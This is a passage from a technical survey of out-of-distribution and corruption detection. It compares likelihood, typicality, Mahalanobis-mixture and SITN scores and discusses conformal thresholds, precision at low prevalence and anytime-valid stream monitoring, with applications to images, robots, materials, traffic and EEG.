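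Changing the score helped more than changing the model. With an ordinary Glow model, the combined score raised the average from 36.2% to 64.5%, and replacing Glow with CovariateFlow added another 8 percentage points. Computing the gradient increased CovariateFlow's time per image from 22.5 to 59.6 milliseconds.

On CIFAR-10-C, the average AUROC was 58.3% for likelihood, 45.5% for the gradient and 74.9% for the combined score. Colour changes did not shift the likelihood in a consistent direction. The likelihood score's AUROC for altered saturation was 16.4% at severity 2 and 96.7% at severity 5.

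Viviers and colleagues attribute the likelihood score's much lower average on ImageNet200-C than on CIFAR-10-C to a smaller number of noise corruptions. But noise makes up nearly the same share of both, with 3 of the 15 types in ImageNet200-C and 4 of the 19 in CIFAR-10-C. The same corruptions also gave very different results on the two datasets. For snow, the AUROC was 74.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 26.4% on ImageNet200-C.

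Some other factor, possibly JPEG compression, may have raised the likelihood of all the corrupted ImageNet200-C images. At severity 1, the likelihood score was below 50% for all 15 corruption types, including noise. ImageNet-C stores its corrupted images as JPEGs, and the table shows that JPEG compression raises the likelihood.

Whatever the cause, this effect makes the combined score miss some corrupted inputs. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood score's AUROC rose from 29.3% at severity 1 to 68.9% at severity 2 and 94.0% at severity 3, so the likelihood moved from above the clean average to below it. At severity 2 it was still fairly close to that average, and the combined score's AUROC was only 42.2%.

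These results all come from pixel models. In a feature mixture, the network determines which corruptions raise the density, so the directions in the table may not apply. The gradient score can still be used on features, but it adds no information for a single Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, because the gradient's length and the density then both depend only on the distance from the mean. With unequal variances, the score weights low-variance directions even more heavily than the Mahalanobis distance does.

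### Two-sided tests

A typicality test flags scores that are too low as well as too high. The 2019 version by Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch of inputs if its average NLL is too far from the training data's average NLL in either direction. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out clean data. A batch can be a single input.

In the 100-dimensional example, a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 87% of samples shrunk by 20%, while the ordinary test would flag almost none. But the two-sided test is less sensitive to noise. With noise of variance 0.3 added to every feature, it would catch about 49% of samples, compared with about 60% for the ordinary test.

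The effect on AUROC has a simple form if clean and corrupted scores follow bell curves with the same spread. If the ordinary score has an AUROC of A, the two-sided score has

A² + (1 − A)².

A two-sided test raises an AUROC of 20% to 68%, whereas reversing the score would raise it to 80%. The test also lowers an AUROC of 80% to 68%, so it makes reversed rankings usable but correct ones less accurate.

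*The Signal in the Noise* tested this on CIFAR-10-C with a newer type of flow. For Gaussian blur the AUROC rose from 20% to 68%, and for reduced contrast from 19% to 69%, as the formula predicts. For fog it rose from 33% to only 48%, below the predicted 56%. The test does worse when corrupted scores are less spread out than clean ones, because many of them lie close to the clean average. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data and face photographs as the OOD data, the AUROC was 42.1%.

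A wide range of scores in clean data also causes false alarms. When SVHN was the out-of-distribution data, most of the images that scored as most unusual on the typicality test were clean CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

A mixture with separate covariances can have the same problem. In the earlier 64-feature example, one component's standard deviations were twice the other's, so typical clean scores from the two differed by about 44. If the components are equally common, the overall average is halfway between those scores. If a shift lowered the NLL of an input from the broad component by 22, the input would score near that average and look typical. Comparing each input with the clean scores of its nearest component would avoid this.

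Two-sided tests are much more powerful on batches than on single inputs. Shrinking the 100 features by 2% lowers the NLL by about 2, which is 0.28 standard deviations for a single input but 2.8 for the average of 100 inputs. However, *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* points out that real batches are rarely all clean or all OOD.

No test based on the NLL alone can detect a change that leaves the NLL's distribution the same. Suppose a corruption raises the variance of 50 features from 1 to 1.5 and lowers that of the other 50 from 1 to 0.5. The squared norm still averages 100, and its standard deviation rises only from 14 to 16, so the NLL's distribution barely changes. But the corruption is easy to detect from the features, because the difference between the two halves' sums of squares rises from an average of 0 to 50, which is 3.5 times its standard deviation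 on clean data.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio divides the clean density by a second density, called the background. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, which is why Le Lan and Dinh consider it more promising. But choosing the background requires guessing what OOD inputs look like.

The best-known version for features is the relative Mahalanobis distance, from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). Its background is a single Gaussian fitted to all the clean features without class labels. If D₀ is the distance under this Gaussian, the score is

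minₖ Dₖ² − D₀².

The paper reports better detection than the plain distance on images, user requests and genetic sequences, with AUROC rising by up to 15 percentage points on the genetic data. Guo and colleagues found that their covariance adjustment also improved the relative distance. The OOD inputs in these comparisons had new content and were not corrupted.

The relative distance is probably less suitable for detecting corruptions. Dₖ² and D₀² contain the same term for any direction that is uncorrelated with the others and in which the class means are equal, so the subtraction removes that term. The means of ten classes differ along at most nine directions, so with 512 features as many as 503 directions could drop out of the score. This would prevent shrinkage along these directions from making an input look normal, but it would also prevent the score from detecting noise along them.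 In the earlier example, noise along a direction with variance 0.0001 would raise both squared distances by 100 and leave the score unchanged.

Another ratio corrects for image complexity by subtracting the size of the image's PNG file from its NLL, since simple images tend to have high likelihoods and also compress well. *The Signal in the Noise* found that this works for some pairs of datasets and fails badly for others. The AUROC for detecting SVHN was 78.2% with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but only 7.7% with a model trained on faces, compared with 17.9% from that model's likelihood alone.

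An engineer could also fit the background to simulated corruptions, but this may make the detector worse at detecting other corruptions. If the background in the 100-dimensional example describes features shrunk by 20%, the log ratio is 0.28‖z‖² plus a constant. The detector would then flag inputs with small norms and score noisy inputs, which have large norms, as especially clean.

### Testing the whole feature vector

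*The Signal in the Noise* introduces SITN, which tests whether the parts of an input look like a random sample instead of reducing the input to its likelihood. SITN uses a flow to convert each CIFAR-10 image into a vector of 3,072 numbers. For a clean image, these numbers should look like independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 has exactly the expected norm, so it would pass a typicality test even though its entries do not follow a bell curve.

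SITN uses two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the vector's entries with the bell curve. The other detects repeating patterns by dividing the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum by the spectrum's mean. This ratio should be about 1 for pure noise. SITN ranks each statistic against its values on clean images and uses the higher rank as the score. It then uses a second set of clean images to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate.

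The table gives the AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10-C, with all severities pooled. DoSE, an earlier method, fits a separate one-dimensional density to each of three statistics from the flow, including the likelihood, and sums the log-densities.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Two-sided typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Gaussian blur | 20 | 68 | 82 | 75 |
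| Motion blur | 26 | 53 | 65 | 90 |
| Contrast | 19 | 69 | 70 | 60 |
| Fog | 33 | 48 | 49 | 64 |
| Snow | 69 | 61 | 78 | 96 |
| Brightness | 68 | 62 | 77 | 82 |
| JPEG compression | 45 | 44 | 65 | 97 |
| All 19 types | 59 | 69 | 78 | 85 |

SITN had the best average and scored above 50% on every corruption. Its lead over the best of the other three methods was largest for pixelation (95% against 61%), JPEG compression and motion blur. It did worse than the plain likelihood on Gaussian noise and worse than the typicality test on reduced contrast. It can also give false alarms on clean images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn these areas into proper noise.

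A similar test is possible for a feature mixture. After finding the nearest component, one can subtract its mean from the features and rescale them by its covariance. If the mixture fits well, the resulting values for clean inputs should be roughly independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. One could then test their distribution as well as their norm.

The pattern test is harder to apply to features because they have no natural order, but one could compare the sums of squares in groups of high-variance and low-variance directions. This would catch the corruption in the 50–50 example. A few hundred features would give a weaker test than 3,072 numbers. Real features also often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the thresholds would have to be set using held-out clean data.

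## How does the check perform on robots, materials and other data?

Outside image classification, researchers have mostly tested the check on new situations, such as unfamiliar objects or cities, rather than on corrupted inputs. Three of the four studies in the table fit mixtures. The fourth, on brain recordings, fits a single Gaussian to each class and is the only one that uses corruptions.

| Study | Features | Components | Basis for choosing them | Shift |
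|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots (*Act, Think or Abstain*) | 1,728 from images and instructions, reduced to 64 | 3 | labelled successes and failures | new objects, positions, instructions and scenes |
| Materials (Yu and colleagues) | 64 to 256, depending on the network | 1 to 128 | BIC | new compositions and crystal structures |
| Traffic (Wiederer and colleagues) | 128 per road user | 6 | AUROC on a development set containing OOD scenes | new cities, rain and snow |
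| Brain recordings (*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*) | averaged output of a late layer | one per class | class labels | filtered, resampled or rearranged signals |

### Robots

*Act, Think or Abstain* uses the check to decide whether a robot should attempt a task. Before the robot moves, a small neural network called the router receives the mixture score and chooses whether the robot should act at once, reason further or abstain. The router learned when to act from successful attempts and when to abstain from failed ones. The examples for reasoning further were artificial features, which were made by blending the features of a successful attempt with those of a failed one.

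The table shows the router's F1 score, in percent, for two robot models, SmolVLA and π₀. F1 combines the share of the router's choices that are right with the share of cases it finds, and each score is an average over the three choices.

| Input to the router | SmolVLA | π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture score, images and text | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Mixture score, images only | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Mixture score, text only | 54.8 | 55.0 |
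| Distance to the nearest training example, images only | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| All four scores | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| The 64 features themselves | 65.5 | 66.0 |

With the same image features, the mixture beat the nearest neighbour by 10 to 11 points. This does not show that several components are needed, because the mixture also replaces the nearest-neighbour score's ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance, which a single Gaussian would also provide. The study states that one Gaussian is too simple for these features, but its comparison includes only the three-component mixture.

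The artificial middle class also inflates the mixture's lead over a router without a density score. A router trained on the raw features recognised the other two classes well but found only 10.5% of the middle cases. Comparing the methods only on whether they predict robot failure avoids this problem. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the mixture-based router had an AUROC of 92.2%, compared with 82.2% for SAFE, which learns to predict failure from the robot model's internal features, and 77.7% for logpZO, a learned density score. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, the figures were 94.1%, 89.5% and 80.9%.

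In simulation, 641 of the router's 682 refusals (94%) stopped an attempt that would have failed. Without the router, the robots failed in about 56% of attempts, so random refusals would have been right only about 56% of the time. The router decides only once, though, so it cannot react if a camera is knocked or smeared halfway through a task.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) scored three-dimensional scans of the scene by their Mahalanobis distance to features from successful attempts. It also tried similarity to the 1, 5 or 10 nearest examples and found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable. This supports using a single Gaussian over nearest neighbours, but the comparison did not include a mixture.

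Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, explain that a humanoid that restocks supermarket shelves might need a mixture because it can move in several valid ways to do the same task, and a single Gaussian could flag the less common ones. But their features describe the configuration of the robot's body, so a fogged camera would affect the score only if it made the robot move strangely.

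*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of monitor on camera images altered with Gaussian noise, colour shifts, blur and other changes. The monitor uses a trained linear function of the features to estimate how much of the task remains, and fits no density. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 15 seconds. If the estimate is still 70% at that point, the gap of 45 percentage points can trigger an alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this monitor competitive with existing ones. It should not raise an alarm for a blur that does not slow the robot, whereas a mixture may flag the blur anyway. But the estimate comes from the same corrupted images, so the corruption could also distort it directly.

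### The running cost of nearest neighbours

A plain nearest-neighbour search compares each input with every stored example, which takes about N × d multiplications per input for N examples with d features. A mixture of K components with separate full covariances takes about K × d².

With 30,000 examples, 64 features and three components, the search takes about 1.9 million multiplications and the mixture about 12,000, roughly 160 times fewer. The search must also store about 1.9 million numbers, compared with about 6,400 for the mixture.

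A mixture with a full covariance for each component is faster than nearest-neighbour search only when N, the number of training examples, is larger than K × d, the number of components times the number of features. If the robot study had kept all 1,728 features, the mixture's advantage would have shrunk from 160 times to about 6 times. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, a full covariance for each class would make the mixture slower than the search, because K × d is about 2 million and there are at most 1.3 million training images. A tied covariance avoids this, since the features can be rescaled once and then compared with each mean. Search indexes can make nearest-neighbour search much faster, usually with an occasional wrong neighbour.

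Neither score is likely to cause much of the robot's delay, which probably comes mostly from other steps, such as extracting the features. The router in *Act, Think or Abstain* delayed the first action by 523 milliseconds when it selected immediate action. The traffic mixture of Wiederer and colleagues needs about eight times as much arithmetic as the robot's mixture, yet it ran in 0.05 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

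Very scarce data also reduced performance more for nearest neighbours than for the mixture. In the robot study, the mixture reached an F1 score of 76% with about 640 examples and 83% with about 3,200, while the nearest-neighbour version got much worse at 64 examples. The mixture used shrinkage to keep its covariances invertible.

### Materials

The MOOD benchmark is the broadest comparison of mixtures with other detectors, and nearly all the detectors fail. Yu and colleagues trained four kinds of graph neural network, which treat a crystal as atoms joined by bonds, to predict five properties, including refractive index and stiffness. They split each dataset in 15 ways, for example into materials with and without oxygen, and treated the smaller group as OOD. After they dropped splits with too few materials, 264 combinations of property, network and split remained.

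The mixture detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, with the number of components chosen by BIC from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Its rivals include three that have not come up so far:

- Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every training example and adds them up.
- An isolation forest cuts the feature space at random and scores an input by how few cuts separate it from the rest.
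- The cosine detector finds the training example whose feature vector points in the most similar direction.

The table gives the mean AUROC in percent over all settings and for two of the networks.

| Detector | All networks | ALIGNN (256 features) | SchNet (64 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 51.3 | 53.2 | 49.8 |
| Single Gaussian, large activations capped | 51.2 | 52.5 | 49.9 |
| 20 nearest neighbours | 51.2 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
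| Cosine | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Kernel density | 51.8 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Normalizing flow | 52.0 | 53.6 | 51.0 |
| Isolation forest | 50.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |

The mixture scored 3 points higher than the average distance to 20 neighbours on ALIGNN and about 1 point lower on SchNet. It was almost level with the single Gaussian on both, so the extra components helped very little. The mixture's FPR95 was 93.5%.

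Cosine, which is a nearest-neighbour method, did best overall. The 20-neighbour detector normalises its features, and for vectors of length one, ordinary distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically. The two detectors therefore differ only in that cosine uses one neighbour instead of 20. Using 50 neighbours was slightly worse than using 20, at 50.8%. One possible reason fewer neighbours worked better is that clean test materials often have a close relative in the training data, and averaging over many neighbours would hide how close it is.

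Yu and colleagues tested whether the features or the detectors were at fault by training a linear classifier to tell clean from OOD features. It averaged about 60% for refractive index and shear stiffness. On some splits for those two properties it came close to 100% while cosine stayed between 50% and 60%, so the detectors were at fault there. On the other three properties the classifier was no better than chance. A network can, for instance, predict resistance to compression from average bond stiffness and density without keeping the details of composition or symmetry that define the splits.

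Some of the "OOD" groups were also hardly unusual. Highly symmetric crystals, for example, tend to lie near the centre of the training data. The networks had larger errors on OOD materials than on clean ones in only 153 of the 264 settings. In those 153, the mixture's AUROC tended to rise by about 9 points, and cosine's by about 18, each time the OOD error doubled relative to the clean error, although the relationship was loose.

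The scores helped somewhat to avoid bad predictions. Rejecting the materials with the highest mixture scores closed 34% of the gap between rejecting at random and rejecting the worst predictions first. A ten-nearest-neighbour detector closed 36%, an isolation forest 35% and a flow 29%, so the choice of detector again made little difference.

### Vehicle trajectories

In 2023 Wiederer and colleagues fitted their mixture to features from 388,406 traffic recordings. They tried eight sizes from 1 to 16 components and kept the one that best detected OOD scenes in a development set. The mixture had an AUROC of 56.8% on the test set, higher than every other method they tested on the same prediction network. The next best method, which used the network's average confidence in its predicted paths, had 54.6%, and SNGP, the Gaussian-process method, had 52.6%.

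The reported lead of 2.8 points is over the best earlier system, which used a different network. On the same network, the lead was 2.2 points. Retraining the predictor with a fixed variance for its predicted positions raised the mixture's AUROC to 59.3%, so a change to the network mattered about as much as the choice of detector. The comparison did not include a nearest-neighbour method.

An AUROC of 56.8% is too low for a useful alarm. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary scenes would catch about 8% of the shifted ones.

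The shifted scenes include rain and snow, but the network receives positions, speeds and a map instead of camera images, so snow doesn't corrupt its inputs the way it corrupts a photograph. Snow can still affect these inputs if people drive differently or if the sensors track them less accurately.

The mixture was also poor at finding bad predictions. Discarding the scenes with the highest scores closed about 28% of the gap between discarding at random and discarding the largest errors first. A small network trained to predict the error closed about 88% of it, so Wiederer and colleagues recommend running both. The two together added 5% to the running time, while running five prediction networks instead of one would add 400%.

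### Corrupted brain recordings

The closest counterpart to CIFAR-10-C outside images is a 2026 study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* applies five kinds of change, four of them at graded severities, to two-second recordings. A classifier labels each recording as normal or abnormal, and the changes do not alter the correct label.

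The study computes a Mahalanobis distance with a tied covariance from the classifier's features. It also computes the likelihood of the raw signal under a flow model, along with the two-sided typicality and SITN scores from the previous section. The table gives the AUROC in percent, at the highest severity where severity levels exist.

| Change to the recording | Softmax | Mahalanobis, features | Likelihood, raw signal | Typicality, raw signal | SITN, raw signal |
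|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 38.3 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 81.6 | 98.9 |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6 | 77.5 | 82.3 | 72.6 | 94.2 |
| Voltages measured between electrode pairs | 75.2 | 78.6 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 99.6 |
| Slow waves removed | 44.6 | 28.5 | 36.7 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Fast waves removed | 51.1 | 54.1 | 1.6 | 97.5 | 99.0 |

The likelihood behaves much as it does on images. Removing fast waves smooths the signal, and the model then assigns almost every corrupted recording a higher likelihood than a clean one. Completely flat recordings had the highest likelihoods. Typicality detects the smoothed recordings well because it flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones.

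The feature-based distance hardly responds to the loss of fast waves, so the classifier's features probably carry little information about them. Removing slow waves produces the reversed ranking mentioned earlier, and stronger filtering makes it worse, lowering the AUROC from 34.8% to 32.1% and then 28.5%. On a second dataset it falls to 15.3%. Slow waves usually carry much of an EEG signal's power, so removing them may weaken the features and pull them towards the class means. By the bell-curve formula, a two-sided test would raise the 28.5% to only about 59%.

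The Mahalanobis distance also missed many recordings with the wrong sampling rate, a corruption that seriously reduced accuracy. The classifier was 80.5% accurate on clean recordings and 67.5% accurate on an equal mix of clean and corrupted ones, which implies about 54.5% on the corrupted half, close to guessing. The distance detected this corruption with an AUROC of only 65.4%. When SITN was set to reject about 1% of clean recordings, it accepted 49.5% of the mix, almost exactly the clean half, and the classifier was 80.7% accurate on the recordings it accepted.

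## What does a high score justify?

The NLL has no natural cut-off between clean and corrupted inputs, so the engineer has to set a threshold using the scores of clean data. Engineers usually decide what share of clean inputs the check may wrongly flag, such as 5%, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of clean inputs exceed. Few clean inputs score high enough to be flagged, but that alone doesn't show that a flagged input is probably corrupted.

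### Setting a threshold

The conformal p-value makes this approach precise. The engineer scores n clean inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the mixture, called the calibration set. The p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

For example, if 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 sets the threshold at the 50th-highest calibration score.

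*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains why this works for any score. Suppose the new input is also clean, and the 1,000 clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top 50. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs, so flagging at the 1% level takes at least 99 of them.

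P-values rank inputs in the same order as the NLL, apart from ties. They therefore cannot improve a poor detector, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out.

The engineer must not calibrate on training scores, because they tend to be lower than those of new clean inputs. In the earlier example with 64 features and 100 components, the gap averaged 4.9, or about 0.86 standard deviations. A threshold set to flag 5% of training inputs would flag about 22% of new clean inputs. Ideally, the calibration set is also separate from any data used to choose the number of components.

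Video frames are not exchangeable, because each frame resembles the one before it. A robot study, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), therefore calibrates on whole trajectories instead of single steps. A camera test could do this by comparing the highest score in a new drive with the highest score in each calibration drive. Ten thousand frames from 19 drives would then count as 19 examples, so no p-value could be below 0.05.

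The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the rate for the set actually in use may be higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines this limitation. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a chosen probability. The table applies both ideas to a 5% target.

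| Calibration inputs | Usual threshold | False alarm rate for 90% of calibration sets | Threshold that keeps the rate below 5% with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th-highest score | 2.0% to 8.9% | 2nd-highest score |
| 1,600 | 80th-highest score | 4.1% to 5.9% | 69th-highest score |

With 100 calibration inputs, the stricter threshold flags only about 2% of clean inputs on average, so it also misses more corruptions. With 1,600, it flags about 4.3% of clean inputs, and the increase in missed corruptions is much smaller.

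Corrupted images left in the calibration set make the check less sensitive. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers in the reference data make p-values too large. For example, if the 20 highest of 1,000 calibration scores come from blurred images, a threshold at the 50th-highest score flags only about 3% of clean inputs instead of the intended 5%.

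### When clean data drift

The guarantee fails if clean inputs change after calibration. *ConformalGuard* bounds the false alarm rate using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is ε, the rate can rise from α to at most α + ε.

Suppose shorter winter days raise clean scores by half a standard deviation. For bell-shaped scores, the distance is about 0.20, so the bound allows a false alarm rate of up to 25%. The actual rate would rise from 5% to about 13%.

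The simplest remedy is to collect new clean data and recalibrate. *ConformalGuard* also recommends doing this after any update to the scoring model. For this check, that means refitting the mixture if the network changes, then scoring a fresh calibration set.

If new clean data are hard to get, the engineer can reweight the old calibration scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues weight each score by how much more or less common similar inputs have become. If night images made up 10% of the calibration set but are now 50% of clean inputs, each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of about 0.56. Reweighting cannot help if the calibration set has no night images.

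Reweighting is risky for a corruption monitor because the engineer usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled incoming images. If many of those images are blurred, the weights will be higher for any blurred calibration images, and the monitor may stop flagging blur.

### How many flags are correct?

Even a good check can produce mostly false alarms when corruption is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are corrupted, and the check catches 90% of those and flags 5% of clean inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 corrupted ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

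The share of flags that are correct is called the precision. If π is the share of inputs that are corrupted, TPR the share of corrupted inputs caught, and FPR the share of clean inputs flagged, then

precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR).

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, one detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble of detectors has a precision of 13%, because the ensemble's false alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

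Precision measured on a test set can therefore be very misleading. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) used one detector on three datasets. In two, 100% and 82% of the cases were real positives, and precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% were real positives, and precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula. Corruption benchmarks often use at least as many corrupted images as clean ones, so precision measured on them would be far higher than the precision on most cameras.

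A higher threshold improves precision but catches fewer corrupted inputs. The table assumes that 1% of inputs are corrupted and that clean and corrupted scores follow bell curves with the same spread. It compares the detector in the example, which has an AUROC of 98%, with one with an AUROC of 76%, about what Tian and colleagues found for the mixture density on CIFAR-10-C.

| Clean inputs flagged | Corruptions caught, AUROC 98% | Precision, AUROC 98% | Corruptions caught, AUROC 76% | Precision, AUROC 76% |
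|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 15% | 26% | 5% |
| 1% | 73% | 42% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 81% | 2% | 16% |

For the weaker detector, no threshold in the table gives useful alarms. A precision of 15% may be good enough if a robot only pauses for a second after each flag, but probably not if someone has to call an engineer each time.

With the stronger detector, an input with a p-value of exactly 0.01 has about an 11% chance of being corrupted, not 99%. A score at this level is 12.5 times as likely for a corrupted input as for a clean one, but clean inputs are 99 times as common.

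*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance footage. Detectors with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.9, which researchers often report as evidence of good performance, can raise about nine false alarms per second on video at ten frames per second.

If the check can process inputs in batches, the engineer can control the share of flags that are false instead of the share of clean inputs flagged. Hennhöfer and colleagues do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the expected share of false flags below 10% in a batch of 1,000 inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k / 1,000, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration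 set, but it is again an average over calibration sets.

The procedure needs a large calibration set when corruption is rare. To flag ten inputs in this batch, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration inputs. With only 499 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.002, so the procedure flags either at least 20 inputs or none.

### A single input or a whole test set?

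In the earlier example with 10,000 images per group, the test set had clearly shifted, but the shifted images were hard to pick out. The same can happen with a larger shift and fewer images. Suppose corruption raises the mean score by half a standard deviation. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs, the standard error of the difference in means is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is about 11 standard errors, so the shift is easy to detect.

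But the AUROC is only about 64%, and a threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs would catch only about 13% of the corrupted ones. Testing more inputs would increase z without changing either figure. With 20 inputs per group, z would be only 1.6, although the corruption would be no harder to detect in any one image.

The engineer should not pool the p-values of a test set as if they were independent. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually low, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues give a case in which pooling raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging the p-values gives the same false alarm rate when the test set is three times as large as the calibration set. An ordinary two-sample test avoids this problem by allowing for chance variation in both sets.

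A difference between two sets also doesn't show that corruption caused it. The corrupted set might contain more boats. In an experiment, the engineer can rule this out by scoring the same images before and after corruption and testing the differences, but in deployment the clean originals are not available.

### Monitoring a stream

A dirty camera affects every image it takes, so a monitor can combine evidence across images. It can do this with an anytime-valid test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. An ordinary test repeated after every image will eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

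Many such tests work like a series of fair bets against the stream being clean. One version described by Hennhöfer and colleagues starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each input, where p is the input's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the expected wealth stays at 1, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. With an alarm set at 20, one input with a p-value of 0.01 would not trigger it from the starting wealth, but two in a row would, because they raise the wealth to 25.

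Comparing every input with the same calibration set makes the p-values dependent. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) shows how to correct for this. Twenty calibration scores divide the number line into 21 intervals, and the first clean input is equally likely to fall in any of them. If it falls in the top interval, that interval is probably wider than average, so the chance that the next clean input also falls there rises from 1/21 to 2/22. The paper's test bets against these updated probabilities.

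Kuang and Xia tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, using all 15 main corruption types at severity 5. The score was the softmax entropy of a ResNet-20, not a feature density, so the results do not show how a Gaussian mixture would perform. The table gives the number of corrupted images needed to detect the shift in 80% of trials.

| Calibration images | Kuang and Xia's test | Standard test that adds incoming images to its reference set |
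|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 |

The standard test is slower partly because corrupted images enter its reference set and make later corrupted images look normal. An engineer could replace softmax entropy with the NLL without weakening the false alarm guarantee, as long as the scoring rule is fixed in advance. Detection speed would depend on how well the NLL responds to the corruption.

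These streams were corrupted from the first image. A shift that begins later takes longer to detect. In simulations with a shift of two standard deviations, the test needed 11 observations when the shift was immediate, 27 when it followed about 200 clean observations, and 113 when it followed about 4,000. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) presents a test designed to adapt quickly to late shifts by repeatedly restarting its betting strategy.

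The main version of Kuang and Xia's test checks whether scores tend to be higher or lower than clean ones. It almost never detected simulated shifts that widened the distribution symmetrically. Adding a second bet on whether scores fall in the tails or near the centre solved this. A two-sided score catches reversed rankings in a similar way. With 20 calibration images, the combined version needed 40 CIFAR-10-C images to detect the shift, instead of 28.

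A small calibration set also limits what any test of this kind can detect, even with an endless stream of images, because new images add no information about the clean distribution, only about the current one. For a shift of half a standard deviation and a 5% false alarm limit, Kuang and Xia's bound limits the detection probability to about 72% with 20 calibration inputs and 97% with 50.

### What a flag leaves undetermined

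A flag does not identify the cause of the high score. A blurred cat and a sharp giraffe can have the same NLL under a mixture fitted to cats and dogs, but they should be handled differently. The network might still recognise the cat, whereas every label it can give the giraffe is wrong.

In test-time adaptation, a network keeps learning from unlabelled inputs after deployment, often by making its predictions more confident. This can help with corrupted images of known classes. In the open-set version, new classes also appear, and becoming more confident about those makes them harder to reject. Some methods therefore sort the inputs first, then raise the network's confidence on the known classes and lower it on the new ones. If a method sorts an image into the wrong group, it pushes the network's confidence on that image in the wrong direction.

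Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how often detectors correctly sort corrupted images into known and new classes. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 76% across five detectors and four datasets. A classifier based on a Gaussian mixture scored 75% on CIFAR-10-C but only 55% on ImageNet-C. This kind of classifier fits its mixture to the scores of incoming images, not to the features of clean ones. Even the best threshold, chosen using the correct answers, left 24% to 40% of images in the wrong group.

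Li and Shelhamer (2026) compared the resulting networks in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. The table gives their results, in percent, on equal numbers of images from CIFAR-10-C and a corrupted version of SVHN, whose house numbers are the new classes.

| Method | Images it learns from | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 81.7 | 77.9 |
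| Tent | all | 85.3 | 70.0 |
| SoTTA | those with confident predictions | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| UniEnt | all, with opposite updates for the two groups | 84.6 | 87.2 |

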